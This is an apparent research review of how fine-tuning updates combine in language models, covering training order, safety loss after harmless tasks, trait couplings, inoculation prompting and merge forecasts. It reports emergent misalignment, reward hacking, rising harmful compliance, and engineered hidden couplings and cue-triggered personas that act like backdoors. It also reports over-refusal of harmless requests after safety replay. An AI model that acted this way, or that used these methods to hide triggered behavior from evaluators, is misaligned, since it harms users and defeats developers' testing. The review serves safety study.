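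Tests with adapters may understate the problem. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko fully fine-tuned three smaller models and found that κ was typically four times as large as with adapters, and in one case 60 times as large.

When the researchers calculated κ from the same examples they used for the training steps, the formula matched the measured differences almost perfectly, with a median ratio of 1.002. The more useful test for a developer is whether it works on new examples. To check this, the researchers estimated the bracket from one sample, took the training steps on a second, and measured the effect on a third. The median cosine similarity between the predicted and actual weight differences was only 0.04, compared with 0.999 when the samples were the same. Forecasts of the change in loss were far less accurate than predicting no change.

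In 73 of this test's 120 cases, the planned step size fell outside the range the researchers had allowed, so the overall result is invalid under their own rules. The figures for new data come from the other 47 cases. Each estimate also used only 60 examples per task, which may be too few to measure curvature reliably.

### Forecasting the better order

A developer may not need to know where the weights will end up. It may be enough to know which order gives a lower loss on some target E, such as a set of candid replies. Multiplying the difference in weights by the target's gradient gives

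L_E(A then B) − L_E(B then A) ≈ η² g_E·(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

A positive value means that B should go first. Sweeney evaluates g_E at the point reached by adding the two steps, which is close to both endpoints. In the two-weight example with task A as the target, the predicted difference is 0.108 and the actual difference is 0.107. The calculation is practical because a computer can find H_B g_A without writing out the matrix H_B.

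In a small Qwen model trained for one step on each data set, the score identified the better order 98.1% of the time for instruction tuning and 98.9% for training on preferences between answers, compared with 50% for guessing. With 20 steps on each, accuracy fell to 73.1% and 72.2%. Sweeney tested up to 50 steps in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The score was right in 93.0% of 1,020 trials after one step per data set, 81.5% after 20 and 65.3% after 50.

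Real fine-tuning usually takes hundreds or thousands of steps and tends to use AdamW, an optimizer that bases each step partly on running averages of earlier gradients. When training switches from warmth to candor, the first candor steps still depend partly on the warmth gradients, which the simple derivation doesn't account for. With AdamW and 20 steps per data set, the score was right only 57.1% of the time. In most of the language-model tests, Sweeney also trained only a few matrices in the last layer. In a test that trained eight layers of the Llama model, accuracy was 80.9%, 11 to 12 points lower than with the last layer alone.

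Better-than-chance forecasts of direction are compatible with the failure on new data, because a score can have the right sign while its size is badly wrong. Some of the signal also seems to carry over between samples. Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, broke the order effect down by token and found that brackets from separate batches of data shared 93 to 97% of their 20 most affected tokens, compared with 35 to 49% for random changes of the same size. For code and legal text, nine of the top 20 tokens were digits.

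In the same paper, Sweeney used the bracket to tell apart two finished models that had been trained on the same two data sets in opposite orders. This worked in 66 of 72 cases (91.7%) after a single step on each data set. Both models were already trained, so this figure does not measure forecasting accuracy. The trace of the order faded as both models trained on a third data set. Among the runs that showed it at the start, the median share left was 27% after four more steps, 14% after eight and 7% after sixteen. Later training may therefore remove most of the immediate effect of order, at least in the direction that the bracket predicts.

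### Long blocks and conflicting data

Chen (2026), in *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, tested a related score on blocks of 162 to 324 steps. Across six pairs of mathematics subjects, the score tended to be lower where order had a larger effect, when it should have been higher. The rank correlations were −0.54 after one pass through the data and −0.60 after three. With only six pairs, chance would produce correlations this strong about a quarter of the time, so this is poor evidence that the score is reliably backwards. Chen also calculated the score from activations, without a target's gradient, so the result doesn't directly test Sweeney's method.

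The better order can depend on how long training lasts, which is a more basic obstacle to predicting it. In four of the six pairs, the order effect changed sign between one pass and three. Most of these changes were within or close to the noise, but for algebra and combinatorics the effect went from +0.078 to −0.062, with a standard error of 0.019. A score that ignores the length of training can't predict the better order for this pair at both lengths.

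Chen's main experiment is closer to the problem of warmth and candor, because its two data sets train different behavior on the same kind of input. Half of the training problems gave the correct number as the answer, and half gave the correct number plus one. The model's answers to new problems showed which convention it had adopted. Chen trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same problems in ten arrangements, from mixing the two conventions in every batch to finishing one before starting the other.

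The result depended on the learning rate, the optimizer's step size, which developers usually reduce toward zero during training. With this standard schedule, nine arrangements that alternated or mixed the conventions all produced models that used the plus-one convention in 41 to 49% of the problems they solved. Training on all the correct answers before any plus-one answers raised this to 87%, the same share as training on plus-one answers alone. The first round of training therefore had almost no effect on which convention the model chose, and the total share of problems solved under either convention hardly changed.

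With a constant learning rate, the same nine arrangements ranged from 36 to 82%, and longer blocks generally gave a higher share to the convention trained last. Chen explains this with a bound that multiplies block length by the influence of any one moment of training on the final model. A shrinking learning rate limits the influence of the last few blocks, but it can't do this when the second convention fills the whole second half of training. The share in that case was still 85% with a constant rate. The experiment used three runs per arrangement and couldn't reliably detect differences below about 7 points, so alternation may have a small effect under the standard schedule too.

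Training for warmth and then for candor resembles Chen's arrangement in which all the training on one convention comes before the other. Where the two traits call for different replies, the one trained last may largely determine the reply. The arrangement of the data stopped mattering when Chen marked the convention in each prompt, but a chatbot user who states something false gives no such sign of whether to be gentle or blunt.

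### Safety after three harmless tasks

Developers train models early on to refuse harmful requests, and any later training can weaken this disposition. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) fine-tuned two chat models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on code completion, German news summaries and science questions. They trained a LoRA adapter for each task in sequence, using all six possible orders. None of the tasks involved harmful content. After each task, they gave the models 240 harmful requests and used a judge model to classify the answers as harmful or not.

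Harmful compliance rose in every training order, on average from 52.1% to 68.7% in Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% in Llama. The size of the increase depended on the order, especially on which task came last. Each task comes last in two orders, so the table gives two final rates per model for each task.

| Last task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 74.6%, 76.2% | 43.3%, 52.1% |
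| German summaries | 62.5%, 73.8% | 27.9%, 33.8% |
| Code | 57.9%, 67.1% | 19.6%, 24.6% |

The best and worst orders differ by 18 points in Mistral and 33 in Llama. Repeating one order with three random seeds gave standard deviations of 1.3 and 2.5 points, so these gaps are much too large to be training noise.

Each task comes first in two of the orders, so the results can also be used to test whether the tasks' effects add up. Code raised Llama's harmful compliance by 24.6 points when trained first, summaries by 22.9 and science questions by 4.6. Adding these to the starting rate predicts 57.9% after all three tasks, well above the actual average of 33.5%. The same calculation predicts 88.7% for Mistral, whose actual average was 68.7%. Adding the changes in log-odds instead gives predictions above 80% for both models, so the choice of scale doesn't explain the shortfall. The tasks may weaken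 some of the same safeguards, which would leave less for later tasks to weaken.

Overlap can't be the whole explanation, because code training raised harmful compliance in both models when it came first but lowered it when it came last, by 9 and 15 points in Mistral and by 3 and 14 in Llama. Perhaps a model that has just trained on code gives less usable answers to harmful requests, but we can't tell from the rates alone. In Llama, science questions instead raised the rate more when they came last (13 to 22 points) than when they came first (5 points). A developer who tested each task on the original model would have picked science questions as the safest of the three, but the Llama models that trained on them last were the least safe.

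Ung and colleagues, cited by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, found that task training reduced safety more when it came after safety training than when it came before.

### What replaying safety data changed

One remedy is replay, which mixes some earlier data into each later round of training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 safety examples to each task's 5,000 examples. Of the 500 safety examples, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless request that looks harmful with a helpful answer. They used these examples either for exposure, which trains the model to give the supplied answers, or for distillation, which trains it to keep its output probabilities on those answers close to the original model's. The table shows averages over three training orders.

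| | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Exposure | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

The harmless requests come from a hard set that the original Llama already mostly refused. On an easier set, exposure raised Llama's refusals from 4.8% to 24.9%, while distillation left them at 4.5%. Distillation therefore preserves the original model's behavior, including Mistral's answering of about half of the harmful requests. Exposure almost eliminates harmful answers but also makes the model refuse many requests it should answer. Changing the mix to 250 examples of each kind reduced these refusals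 by 11 to 15 points in two of Mistral's training orders and raised compliance with harmful requests by 1 to 6 points.

The effects of exposure and distillation don't add in Mistral. Each method lowers harmful compliance when used alone, but using both leaves it at 7.1%, higher than with exposure alone. Changing the scale can't make the effects additive, because two reductions can't sum to a smaller reduction than one of them. The combination probably does worse than exposure alone because distillation pulls Mistral back toward the original model, which answered many harmful requests.

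Replay also made order much less important. With both methods, harmful compliance across all six orders ranged only from 6.2 to 8.8% in Mistral and from 0.8 to 2.1% in Llama. Some of this narrowing is a floor effect, since rates this low have little room to vary. Still, the result suggests that sequential training could work better if the data for the second trait included some examples of the first. For the companion chatbot, the training data for candor would still include warm replies. This makes sequential training more like joint training, but the refusals show that the examples need to be chosen carefully.

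The internal measurements did not reflect these differences well. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked the direction in each model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and is linked to refusal. In Mistral, its cosine similarity to the original direction was 0.74 after training without replay and 0.72 after exposure. The direction had turned by about the same amount in both models, although one answered 70% of harmful requests and the other answered 1%.

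The difference didn't show up in scores on the three tasks either. Mistral's average score on code completion, for example, was between 53 and 54 out of 100 with or without replay. A developer who tested only the trained skills would have had little reason to prefer one model over another.

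## Are links between traits fixed, or can training make and break them?

Training a model to be warm can also make it flatter users, and training it on insecure code can make it broadly malicious. If pretraining fixes these links, researchers could map them and developers could allow for them. But if later training can create new links, two versions of a model that behave alike may respond differently to the same fine-tuning, and each would need its own map. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that training can create links, weaken them, and make them show only when the prompt contains a particular cue.

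### Making a link with documents

In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) call two behaviors coupled if fine-tuning a model for one also brings out the other. To test whether they could create such a coupling, they invented three characters with two behaviors each. One loves owls and acacia trees. Another is an alien who studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity. The third, Ducky, explains science like a cheerful rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends.

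Hahm and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 documents about each character, including encyclopedia entries, news articles and excerpts from novels. They mixed these with an equal amount of ordinary web text and trained all of a model's weights on the mixture to predict the next word, as in pretraining. They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the character's behaviors. For Ducky, the answers explained science in a rubber duck's voice and never dealt with friendship. They then asked the model ten questions about the other behavior, ten times each, and a judge model counted how many answers showed it.

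The other behavior appeared in 0% of answers after either the documents alone or fine-tuning alone. With both steps, it appeared in 23 to 93% of answers, across the three characters and two models. For example, a model that had seen the documents and was fine-tuned only to talk like a rubber duck also told users to let their friendships drift away.

The additive prediction here is 0%, since neither step has a measurable effect by itself. Two effects too small to show up in 100 answers could still add up to a large one in log-odds. If each step alone raised the rate from 0.01% to 3%, adding the shifts in log-odds would predict about 90% for both together. But fine-tuning on owls alone would then have to make a model 300 times as likely to name the acacia as its favorite tree, which seems implausible.

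Hahm and colleagues trained on similar behaviors that the documents did not describe, such as a love of eagles or an interest in chemistry, to test whether any fine-tuning would bring out the second behavior. They also tried to bring it out without fine-tuning. The table shows how often it appeared in Qwen3.5-9B. For comparison, fine-tuning on the first behavior brought it out 49 to 93% of the time.

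| After training on the documents | Acacia trees | Conquest | Against friendships |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further step | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on two similar behaviors | 0%, 9% | 0%, 10% | 0%, 4% |
| System prompt asking for the first behavior | 56% | 47% | 45% |
| Steering toward the first behavior, best setting | 60% | 90% | 70% |
| Unlearning, then fine-tuning on the first behavior | 0% | 0% | 0% |

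The control for the owl lover is weaker than it looks because the instructions for writing its documents included the rule that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree. A model trained to love eagles was therefore following the documents when it didn't choose acacias. Ducky's instructions had no such rule, and its controls still gave only 0% and 4%.

The steering figures are the best results from many combinations of layer and strength, with ten answers for each, so they probably overstate the typical effect. But no combination brought out the second behavior in a model that had not seen the documents. The link didn't depend on the two behaviors having similar directions. Hahm and colleagues removed the second behavior's direction from the steering vector for the first, and the best settings still gave 60 to 80%. A developer who looked for links by comparing steering vectors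 could therefore miss this one.

Unlearning trains a model to give less probability to a set of unwanted answers. If r is an answer's probability divided by its probability before unlearning, Hahm and colleagues' method minimizes

(2/β) log(1 + r^β)

where β is a constant, set to 0.1. The loss falls as r falls. It took only 50 training steps on examples of the second behavior to prevent that behavior from appearing later. This suppresses the behavior itself, so it doesn't prove that the link is gone, and it works only if the developer already knows which behavior to suppress.

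Links can also run in only one direction. Fine-tuning on the love of acacias brought out the love of owls in every answer, and fine-tuning on conquest brought out the interest in quantum mechanics in 97% of answers. But training a model to discourage friendships never brought out the rubber-duck voice. Hahm and colleagues suggest that the training answers may have worked against that voice because they wrote them in an ordinary one.

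### Links that chain

Hahm and colleagues tested whether a developer could find links by searching the training data for behaviors that appear together. They added 1,000 documents that linked each character's second behavior to a third. For Ducky, whose second behavior was discouraging friendships, the new documents described an AI that wants the user to itself and recommends whisky as a birthday present for classmates, hoping to cause a quarrel. These documents did not mention rubber ducks. A judge model checked all 8,098 documents for the three characters and found none that described the first and third behaviors together.

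Fine-tuning on the rubber-duck voice now led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of answers about presents. Fine-tuning on quantum mechanics led it to ask for a vast solar collector around the star Polaris in 71%. The model trained to love owls always named the South Korean city of Gumi as its favorite.

By contrast, Chen and colleagues found that models with two merged adapters usually couldn't combine a fact from one with a fact from the other. Behaviors may chain more easily because a model can attach all three to one character, while a question about two facts requires it to look up one fact before the other. But the training also differed. Hahm and colleagues trained on both sets of documents together, so their result doesn't show that merging two separately trained updates would form the same chain.

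Hahm and colleagues also used documents that stated the links unusually plainly and made up half of the training text. They leave open whether similar links form in ordinary pretraining, where two traits of a character may appear together only occasionally among billions of other documents.

### Training the weights beneath a frozen adapter

An independent researcher used a more direct method in 2026, which reversed the usual LoRA setup. The researcher first trained an adapter BA that made a small Qwen model write in capital letters, then froze it and trained the model's own weights W to minimize

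L_owl(W + BA) + L_normal(W)

L_owl is the error on answers that express a love of owls, and L_normal is the error on the model's usual answers. Training alternated between minimizing L_owl with the adapter attached and minimizing L_normal with it detached. The finished model behaved normally without the adapter.

Other ways of getting the model to write in capital letters, including a newly trained adapter, a steering vector and a few examples in the prompt, also brought out the love of owls. A system prompt asking for capitals didn't bring it out, although system prompts did activate the links that Hahm and colleagues made with documents. The researcher suspects that a model following such a prompt stays in its usual assistant character, while the other methods move it out of that character.

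The researcher then linked the love of owls to emergent misalignment, using an adapter trained on bad financial advice and a larger Qwen model (7 billion parameters). With new adapters trained on the same financial data, the model named owls as its favorite animal 91.7% of the time. With adapters trained on two other kinds of harmful advice, it did so 64.2% and 74.2% of the time, though these results varied more between runs. The love of owls was therefore linked at least partly to something the misaligned models share, not only to finance.

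This method deliberately trains the cross term that the additive prediction leaves out. The change to the base weights does not affect normal behavior, and the harmful advice has nothing to do with owls. The two changes produce the preference only in combination, so testing either one alone would not reveal it.

The same approach can weaken a link. In each of five rounds, the researcher trained a new adapter on bad medical advice and froze it, then trained the weights beneath it to keep the model's answers outside medicine close to the original model's, both with and without the adapter. Afterward, the researcher fine-tuned the resulting model on each kind of harmful advice.

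| New adapter trained on | Broad misalignment, before and after | Harmful advice in its own field, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 26% → 11% | 56% → 46% |
| Financial advice | 50.9% → 26% | 90.3% → 91.9% |
| Sports advice | 21.5% → 8.9% | 89.5% → 90.8% |

Broad misalignment fell by 1.0 to 1.1 in log-odds for all three adapters, although the decoupling used only medical ones. These similar drops fit the evidence from Nadaf and others that adapters for different kinds of bad advice act through a shared direction. Narrow harm in finance and sports hardly changed, so the decoupling didn't simply make the model resistant to fine-tuning. In contrast, when Nadaf removed the persona subspace, the narrow bad advice disappeared as well.

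This is a small proof of concept. Much of the broad misalignment remained after five rounds, and the researcher has not yet tested whether the decoupling harms the model's other behavior. The link could also have become conditional, so that the model still gives misaligned answers to general questions set in a hospital, for example.

### Changing what the data imply about the speaker

Inoculation leaves the model's existing links between traits in place and is meant to keep fine-tuning from activating them. The developer instructs the model in the training prompts to produce the unwanted behavior, then leaves that instruction out when people use the model.

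On the persona view, bad behavior is weak evidence about character when the user has asked for it. Suppose that, without being asked, a malicious character would write insecure code 90% of the time and an ordinary assistant 1% of the time. Seeing such code multiplies the odds that the speaker is malicious by 90. If the user has asked for insecure code and both characters would write it 90% of the time, seeing it doesn't change the odds.

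Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first showed the effect on harmless traits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without inoculation, the model learned both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the prompts instead included an instruction about capitals, the model later answered in Spanish in ordinary letters.

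The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code, on reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and on unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. All three caused some broad misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the broad misalignment in each case, though the models still learned the narrow behavior.

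Another explanation, which doesn't involve characters, is that training changes the weights less when the instruction already makes the trait likely. If a model gives probability p to the next word in a training answer, the training step pushes up that word's score in proportion to 1 − p. A word with a probability of 1% gets a push of 0.99, while one with a probability of 90% gets a push of 0.1. Both explanations require the instruction to describe the trait, and a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention the code's hidden errors gave no protection.

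Inoculation can even use links that training has just made. Tan and colleagues taught a small Qwen model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals, then fine-tuned it on answers in capitalized Spanish. During that fine-tuning, the prompt "You are Bob" was about as effective as a direct instruction to speak Spanish at keeping the model from learning to answer in Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, and it is unclear why.

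### Choosing the instruction

Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on cheating in code, a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, sycophancy and toxic replies. The method reduced the unwanted behavior in all four settings and mostly preserved the skill that the data taught. Instructions that brought out the behavior more strongly before training tended to prevent it better, with correlations of 0.57 for both cheating and sycophancy, 0.69 for toxicity and 0.90 for the reviews.

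A developer could therefore test candidate instructions before training, but the results don't reliably predict which will work. One model followed none of the instructions to cheat, so its responses couldn't help rank them, although some worked well in training. Small wording changes also mattered. In the sycophancy test, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

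The sycophancy test resembles the companion chatbot's problem. In the training data, users always proposed correct solutions and the model praised them, which could teach it to agree with anyone. Instructions stating that the user was right reduced later agreement with wrong solutions. Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but mostly left agreement unchanged or increased it. A developer who wants warmth without flattery would probably need an instruction about agreeing with users rather than one about being warm.

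Wichers and colleagues list further limits. The developer has to know the unwanted behavior in advance. In early tests on cheating and toxicity, longer training seemed to weaken the protection. Two of the six models they tested also became more willing to misbehave when explicitly asked.

### Misalignment behind a cue

Inoculation may confine a trait to certain prompts without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with a data set in which a small share of the answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography. After ordinary training, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same unusual format as those examples. Inoculating it with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated this behavior in nine of ten runs when the instruction was absent. When the instruction was present, those nine models showed the behavior close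 to 100% of the time, well above the rate without inoculation.

Other prompts triggered it too, including "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results varied widely between runs, and with a different inoculation instruction, only close paraphrases triggered it. In a separate test, models inoculated while learning insecure code became misaligned under benign prompts, such as one describing a "maximally truth-seeking AI".

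These leaks also affect the control experiment that presented insecure code as teaching material, which is key evidence for the persona view. Dubiński and colleagues repeated this training with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. But when they framed the same questions as preparation for a class, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. The teaching context had apparently limited where the bad character appeared, as well as how often. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect, with 0.3% of answers misaligned.

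Training on a model's own outputs can reduce the leak. After training on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 was misaligned under the original instruction 21.6% of the time if another model had written the answers and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Written reasoning seemed to account for only a small part of the drop in DeepSeek-V3.1's rate, which fell from 18.4% to 3.1% after training on answers with reasoning and to 6.3% after training on answers from the same source with the reasoning deleted.

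According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic researchers found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in reinforcement learning, and they now use it in training Claude. Those tests left out the inoculation instruction, so they don't measure how much misalignment remains when the instruction is present.

### A word with no earlier meaning

Inoculation may leak because an ordinary instruction shares words and associations with many other prompts. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried a new token with no prior meaning. They gave it meaning during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning for chat, by training a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of documents about AIs that misbehave for research purposes when the token is present and behave well otherwise.

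O'Brien and colleagues first used 200,000 ordinary conversations to teach the model to chat. They then fine-tuned it on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with the new token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token. They included versions of the advice in German or Shakespearean English to check whether harmless traits in the same data would still carry over, and found that they did.

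| Test prompt | Risky advice | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, model without the documents | 49% | 41% |
| Ordinary prompt | 21% | 17% |
| "Sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| "Simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| "Quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

The last four rows are for the model trained on the documents. None of these prompts contained the token, but a related word undid much of the protection, and "quarantine" undid nearly all of it. Before fine-tuning on risky advice, the same prompts produced almost no misalignment.

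The documents about unsafe behavior lowered broad misalignment by 20 points. Documents that linked the token to baking, the Golden Gate Bridge or no change in behavior still lowered it by 13 points on average. Much of the effect may therefore come from having an unusual token in the training prompts, because the model can tie its new behavior to the token whatever the token means.

More documents didn't always help. In a separate series of runs, broad misalignment was lowest, at 19%, with 300 million tokens of documents and rose to 26% with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that with so many examples, the model may learn the bad behavior more strongly than the condition attached to it. The method was ineffective in a 30-billion-parameter model and gave mixed results in one with 550 billion.

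Ordinary inoculation prompts prevented risky advice better than the documents did, and worked about as well against broad misalignment. The documents did better in one reinforcement learning test, where the mixture covering several kinds of unsafe behavior worked in every run and inoculation prompts failed in at least one. But when training also rewarded the model for following formatting instructions, similar instructions in later questions brought back some of the misalignment.

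It is unclear how long such links last. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports that the effects of documents about misaligned AIs tended to disappear after training for reasoning. That finding may not apply to the links Hahm and colleagues created, because it concerns visible behavior and their links were invisible until later fine-tuning activated them. The link O'Brien and colleagues created with their documents survived training on 200,000 conversations, but commercial models go through far more training.

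### Changeable links and the three views

If training can change the links between traits, a developer who relies on the additive view has to measure side effects on the exact model that will receive the updates. A warmth adapter that was harmless on last month's model may have side effects on this month's. Additive predictions can still work within one starting model, because they already include side effects from existing links. They fail when one of the updates being combined creates the link. For example, an update trained on documents about Ducky and another trained on the rubber-duck voice would each look harmless in separate tests of how the model treats friendships.

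The interference view doesn't explain the new links well, because the unexpected behavior in these experiments didn't require one trait to weaken another. Merging rules such as TIES also can't detect these links, because they compare the sizes and signs of the updates, while the link to owls depended on how the base weights responded to an adapter. Unlearning and decoupling do resemble interference, but a useful kind, in which one round of training weakens a side effect of the next.

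The persona view gains the most, because it predicts that documents about a character can determine which traits come together later. It can also explain why Ducky's link runs one way, since many characters might discourage friendships but few talk like rubber ducks. But it has to allow the set of characters to change during training. It also has trouble explaining why a prompt with an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters still elicited the Hitler persona. That result looks more like an association with particular words than an inference about who is speaking.

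If links can be made on purpose, the developer of the companion chatbot might try to link warmth to candor. Training the model first on documents about a mentor who is both kind and frank might cause the later warmth training to increase candor too. Nobody has yet tried this with these two traits. The developer would have to check that the model is also candid when the user is sad or insists on a false belief, because a link that holds on neutral questions may not hold in those cases.

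## Can the result be forecast from the parts?

A forecast is useful to a developer only if it takes less work than building and testing the combined model. The forecasts that take the least work need only the weight updates, while others need the model's activations, the training data or a trial run. Some forecasts estimate how much of a trained skill survives, and others predict which untrained behaviors will appear.

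### Angles and overlaps between updates

The simplest measure is the cosine similarity between two task vectors, which treats each update as one long list of numbers. Subspace overlap instead uses the structure of the matrices. Any update to a matrix is a sum of pieces,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

and each piece responds to an input direction v and writes an output direction u, with strength σ. The overlap measures how nearly the strongest input directions of two updates span the same space.

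The two measures can give different results. If updates A and B have one piece each, their cosine is (u_A·u_B)(v_A·v_B). Two updates that respond to the same inputs but write perpendicular outputs therefore have a cosine of 0, even though their inputs overlap completely. Warmth and candor updates could be an example, since both have to respond when a user states something false.

In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 28 measures on merges of image classifiers. They fine-tuned two CLIP models on 20 tasks each, merged all 190 pairs of fine-tunes with five methods, and recorded how much of each fine-tune's original accuracy survived the merge. The cosine between task vectors barely predicted this outcome, with a correlation between −0.001 and 0.082 depending on the method.

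A weighted sum of the measures did better. Zhou and colleagues fitted the weights separately for each merging method and tested them on pairs that included a task left out of the fitting. The correlation between forecast and actual results averaged 0.54 for one CLIP model and 0.65 for the other, so the forecasts explained roughly 30 to 42% of the variation between pairs. They can help a developer choose which pair to merge first, but they don't estimate the accuracy of a particular merge.

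The most useful signal was the distance between the two models' gradients. Pairs with similar gradients merged better under every method. Leaving out the gradient measures lowered the correlation by 0.13 to 0.15, compared with only about 0.01 for leaving out the cosine and other comparisons of whole task vectors. Computing gradients requires examples from each task, but ten per task were enough here.

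Overlap between the strongest input directions also had a positive weight for every method, which is surprising if perpendicular updates are supposed to merge best. The weight is hard to interpret, though, because the overlap on its own barely correlated with the outcome (−0.07 to 0.06). It seems to help mainly by correcting the other measures.

The remaining signals varied with the merging method. Activation similarity, measured by a dot product, correlated with success at 0.57 for a method that makes the updates' main directions perpendicular, but at −0.08 for TIES. With two fine-tunes, weight averaging and task arithmetic add the same task vectors and differ only in strength, yet they shared only two of their five most important signals in one of the CLIP models. A measure that works at one strength may therefore fail at another.

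### Perpendicular updates can still interact

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, removed all overlap between the adapters' outputs. Their method randomly selects at most one adapter to contribute to each coordinate of a layer's output, then scales up the remaining values to compensate. No two adapters' outputs share a nonzero coordinate, so their dot product is exactly zero for any input.

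In one experiment, researchers trained 30 adapters for an image generator, one per concept, and merged every pair by plain addition and by a perpendicular merge, which drops coordinates so that the adapters don't overlap. Five people then judged which of two images better represented both concepts. They preferred plain addition in 81.3% of comparisons, probably because dropping coordinates made the images worse. In a fairer comparison, against a control that drops just as many coordinates but lets the adapters overlap, the perpendicular merge won only 52.7% of the time.

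Zhang and colleagues conclude that perpendicular outputs aren't enough to keep the adapters' meanings apart. They didn't ask the judges about meaning separately from image quality, so the study can't rule out a small benefit.

One reason to expect this result is that the cross term τ₁·Hτ₂ can be nonzero even when the updates are perpendicular (τ₁·τ₂ = 0). In the toy model that multiplies two weights, for example, the two updates are perpendicular but their effects don't add exactly.

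Later layers can also use two perpendicular changes for the same behavior, as Soligo and colleagues found with emergent misalignment.

### What an adapter's spectrum can show

An update's spectrum is the set of strengths σ of its pieces, which a developer can compute without running the model. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) made 38 adapters for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Ten came from ordinary fine-tuning on good answers. Others came from preference training with the labels reversed, which taught the model to prefer either the more harmful or the less helpful of two answers. Paul gave a classifier each adapter's spectrum, layer by layer, and the angles between its main output directions and those of an average ordinary adapter.

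The classifier told the harmful adapters from the unhelpful ones without error, although the test included only five adapters. Both kinds had the same training method and settings, so the difference must have come from the data. Paul also found a rank correlation of 0.72, over 24 adapters, between the classifier's estimate of how likely an adapter was to be abnormal and how often the model complied with harmful requests.

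That correlation may partly reflect the training method, because all the ordinary adapters came from supervised fine-tuning and all the abnormal ones from preference training. It also depends on what the adapters learned. The classifier detected both the harmful and the unhelpful adapters as abnormal, but harmful compliance averaged 26.6% for the harmful adapters and only 15.3% for the unhelpful ones, compared with 11.2% for the ordinary ones. The score is therefore a useful forecast of harm only if the training targeted harm.

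The classifier also failed on adapters that Paul built from steering vectors. These adapters reduced the model's output to repetition, but the classifier rated them all healthier than any of the preference-trained adapters. A developer who screens public adapters this way would need to know how they were trained.

### A general part and a specific part

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, split adapters into parts and measured how much behavior each part carries. They trained six adapters for each of ten models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each adapter's data expressed one belief: that the speaker is worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. After training, the models chose questionnaire replies that fit the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage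 points more often, even on kinds of question the training didn't cover.

For three of the models, they wrote each weight update as

ΔW = S ± V + R

S is the part that all six adapters share, V separates the negative beliefs from the positive ones, and R is specific to one belief. These parts were estimated from two training runs and removed from adapters produced by a third run. The table shows the shift toward the trained belief, in percentage points.

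| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full adapter | 23.1 | 19.4 | 17.5 |
| Only S and V | 8.9 | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| Own R removed | 18.1 | 13.9 | 14.7 |
| Another belief's R removed | 21.9 | 18.6 | 17.5 |

The shared and good-or-bad parts alone produced 36 to 47% of the shift, which suggests that the specific part accounts for more than half. But removing the specific part lowered the shift by only 16 to 28%, probably because each training run stores the belief in partly different weights, so an estimate of the specific part from other runs misses much of it. The effects of the parts also may not sum to the effect of the whole. Either way, a developer with a library of known components could forecast only some of what a new adapter will do.

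Wu and colleagues also tested how well a simple description of the training predicts which untrained answers will change. They fitted it on nine models and tested it on the tenth. Whether an answer was positive or negative explained 30% of the variation, and adding the trained belief and its opposite raised this to 42%. The questionnaire is noisy, with a reliability of about 0.66, so no forecast could have explained much more than two thirds of the variation.

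Beck's cognitive model, the basis of cognitive behavioral therapy, describes how people's beliefs about themselves shape what they notice and attempt. For behavior outside the questionnaire, the researchers used this model to choose in advance which belief should affect each behavior most. Two of these predictions held in all five sets of adapters they tested. For one of them, models trained to sound incapable gave "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as models trained to sound capable, on questions that both could answer. Other predictions failed, and the belief of being unlovable had no clear effect of its own on behavior.

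This is a promising way to forecast side effects because it only requires understanding what the data express. But it covered one belief at a time and did not forecast the result of merging two.

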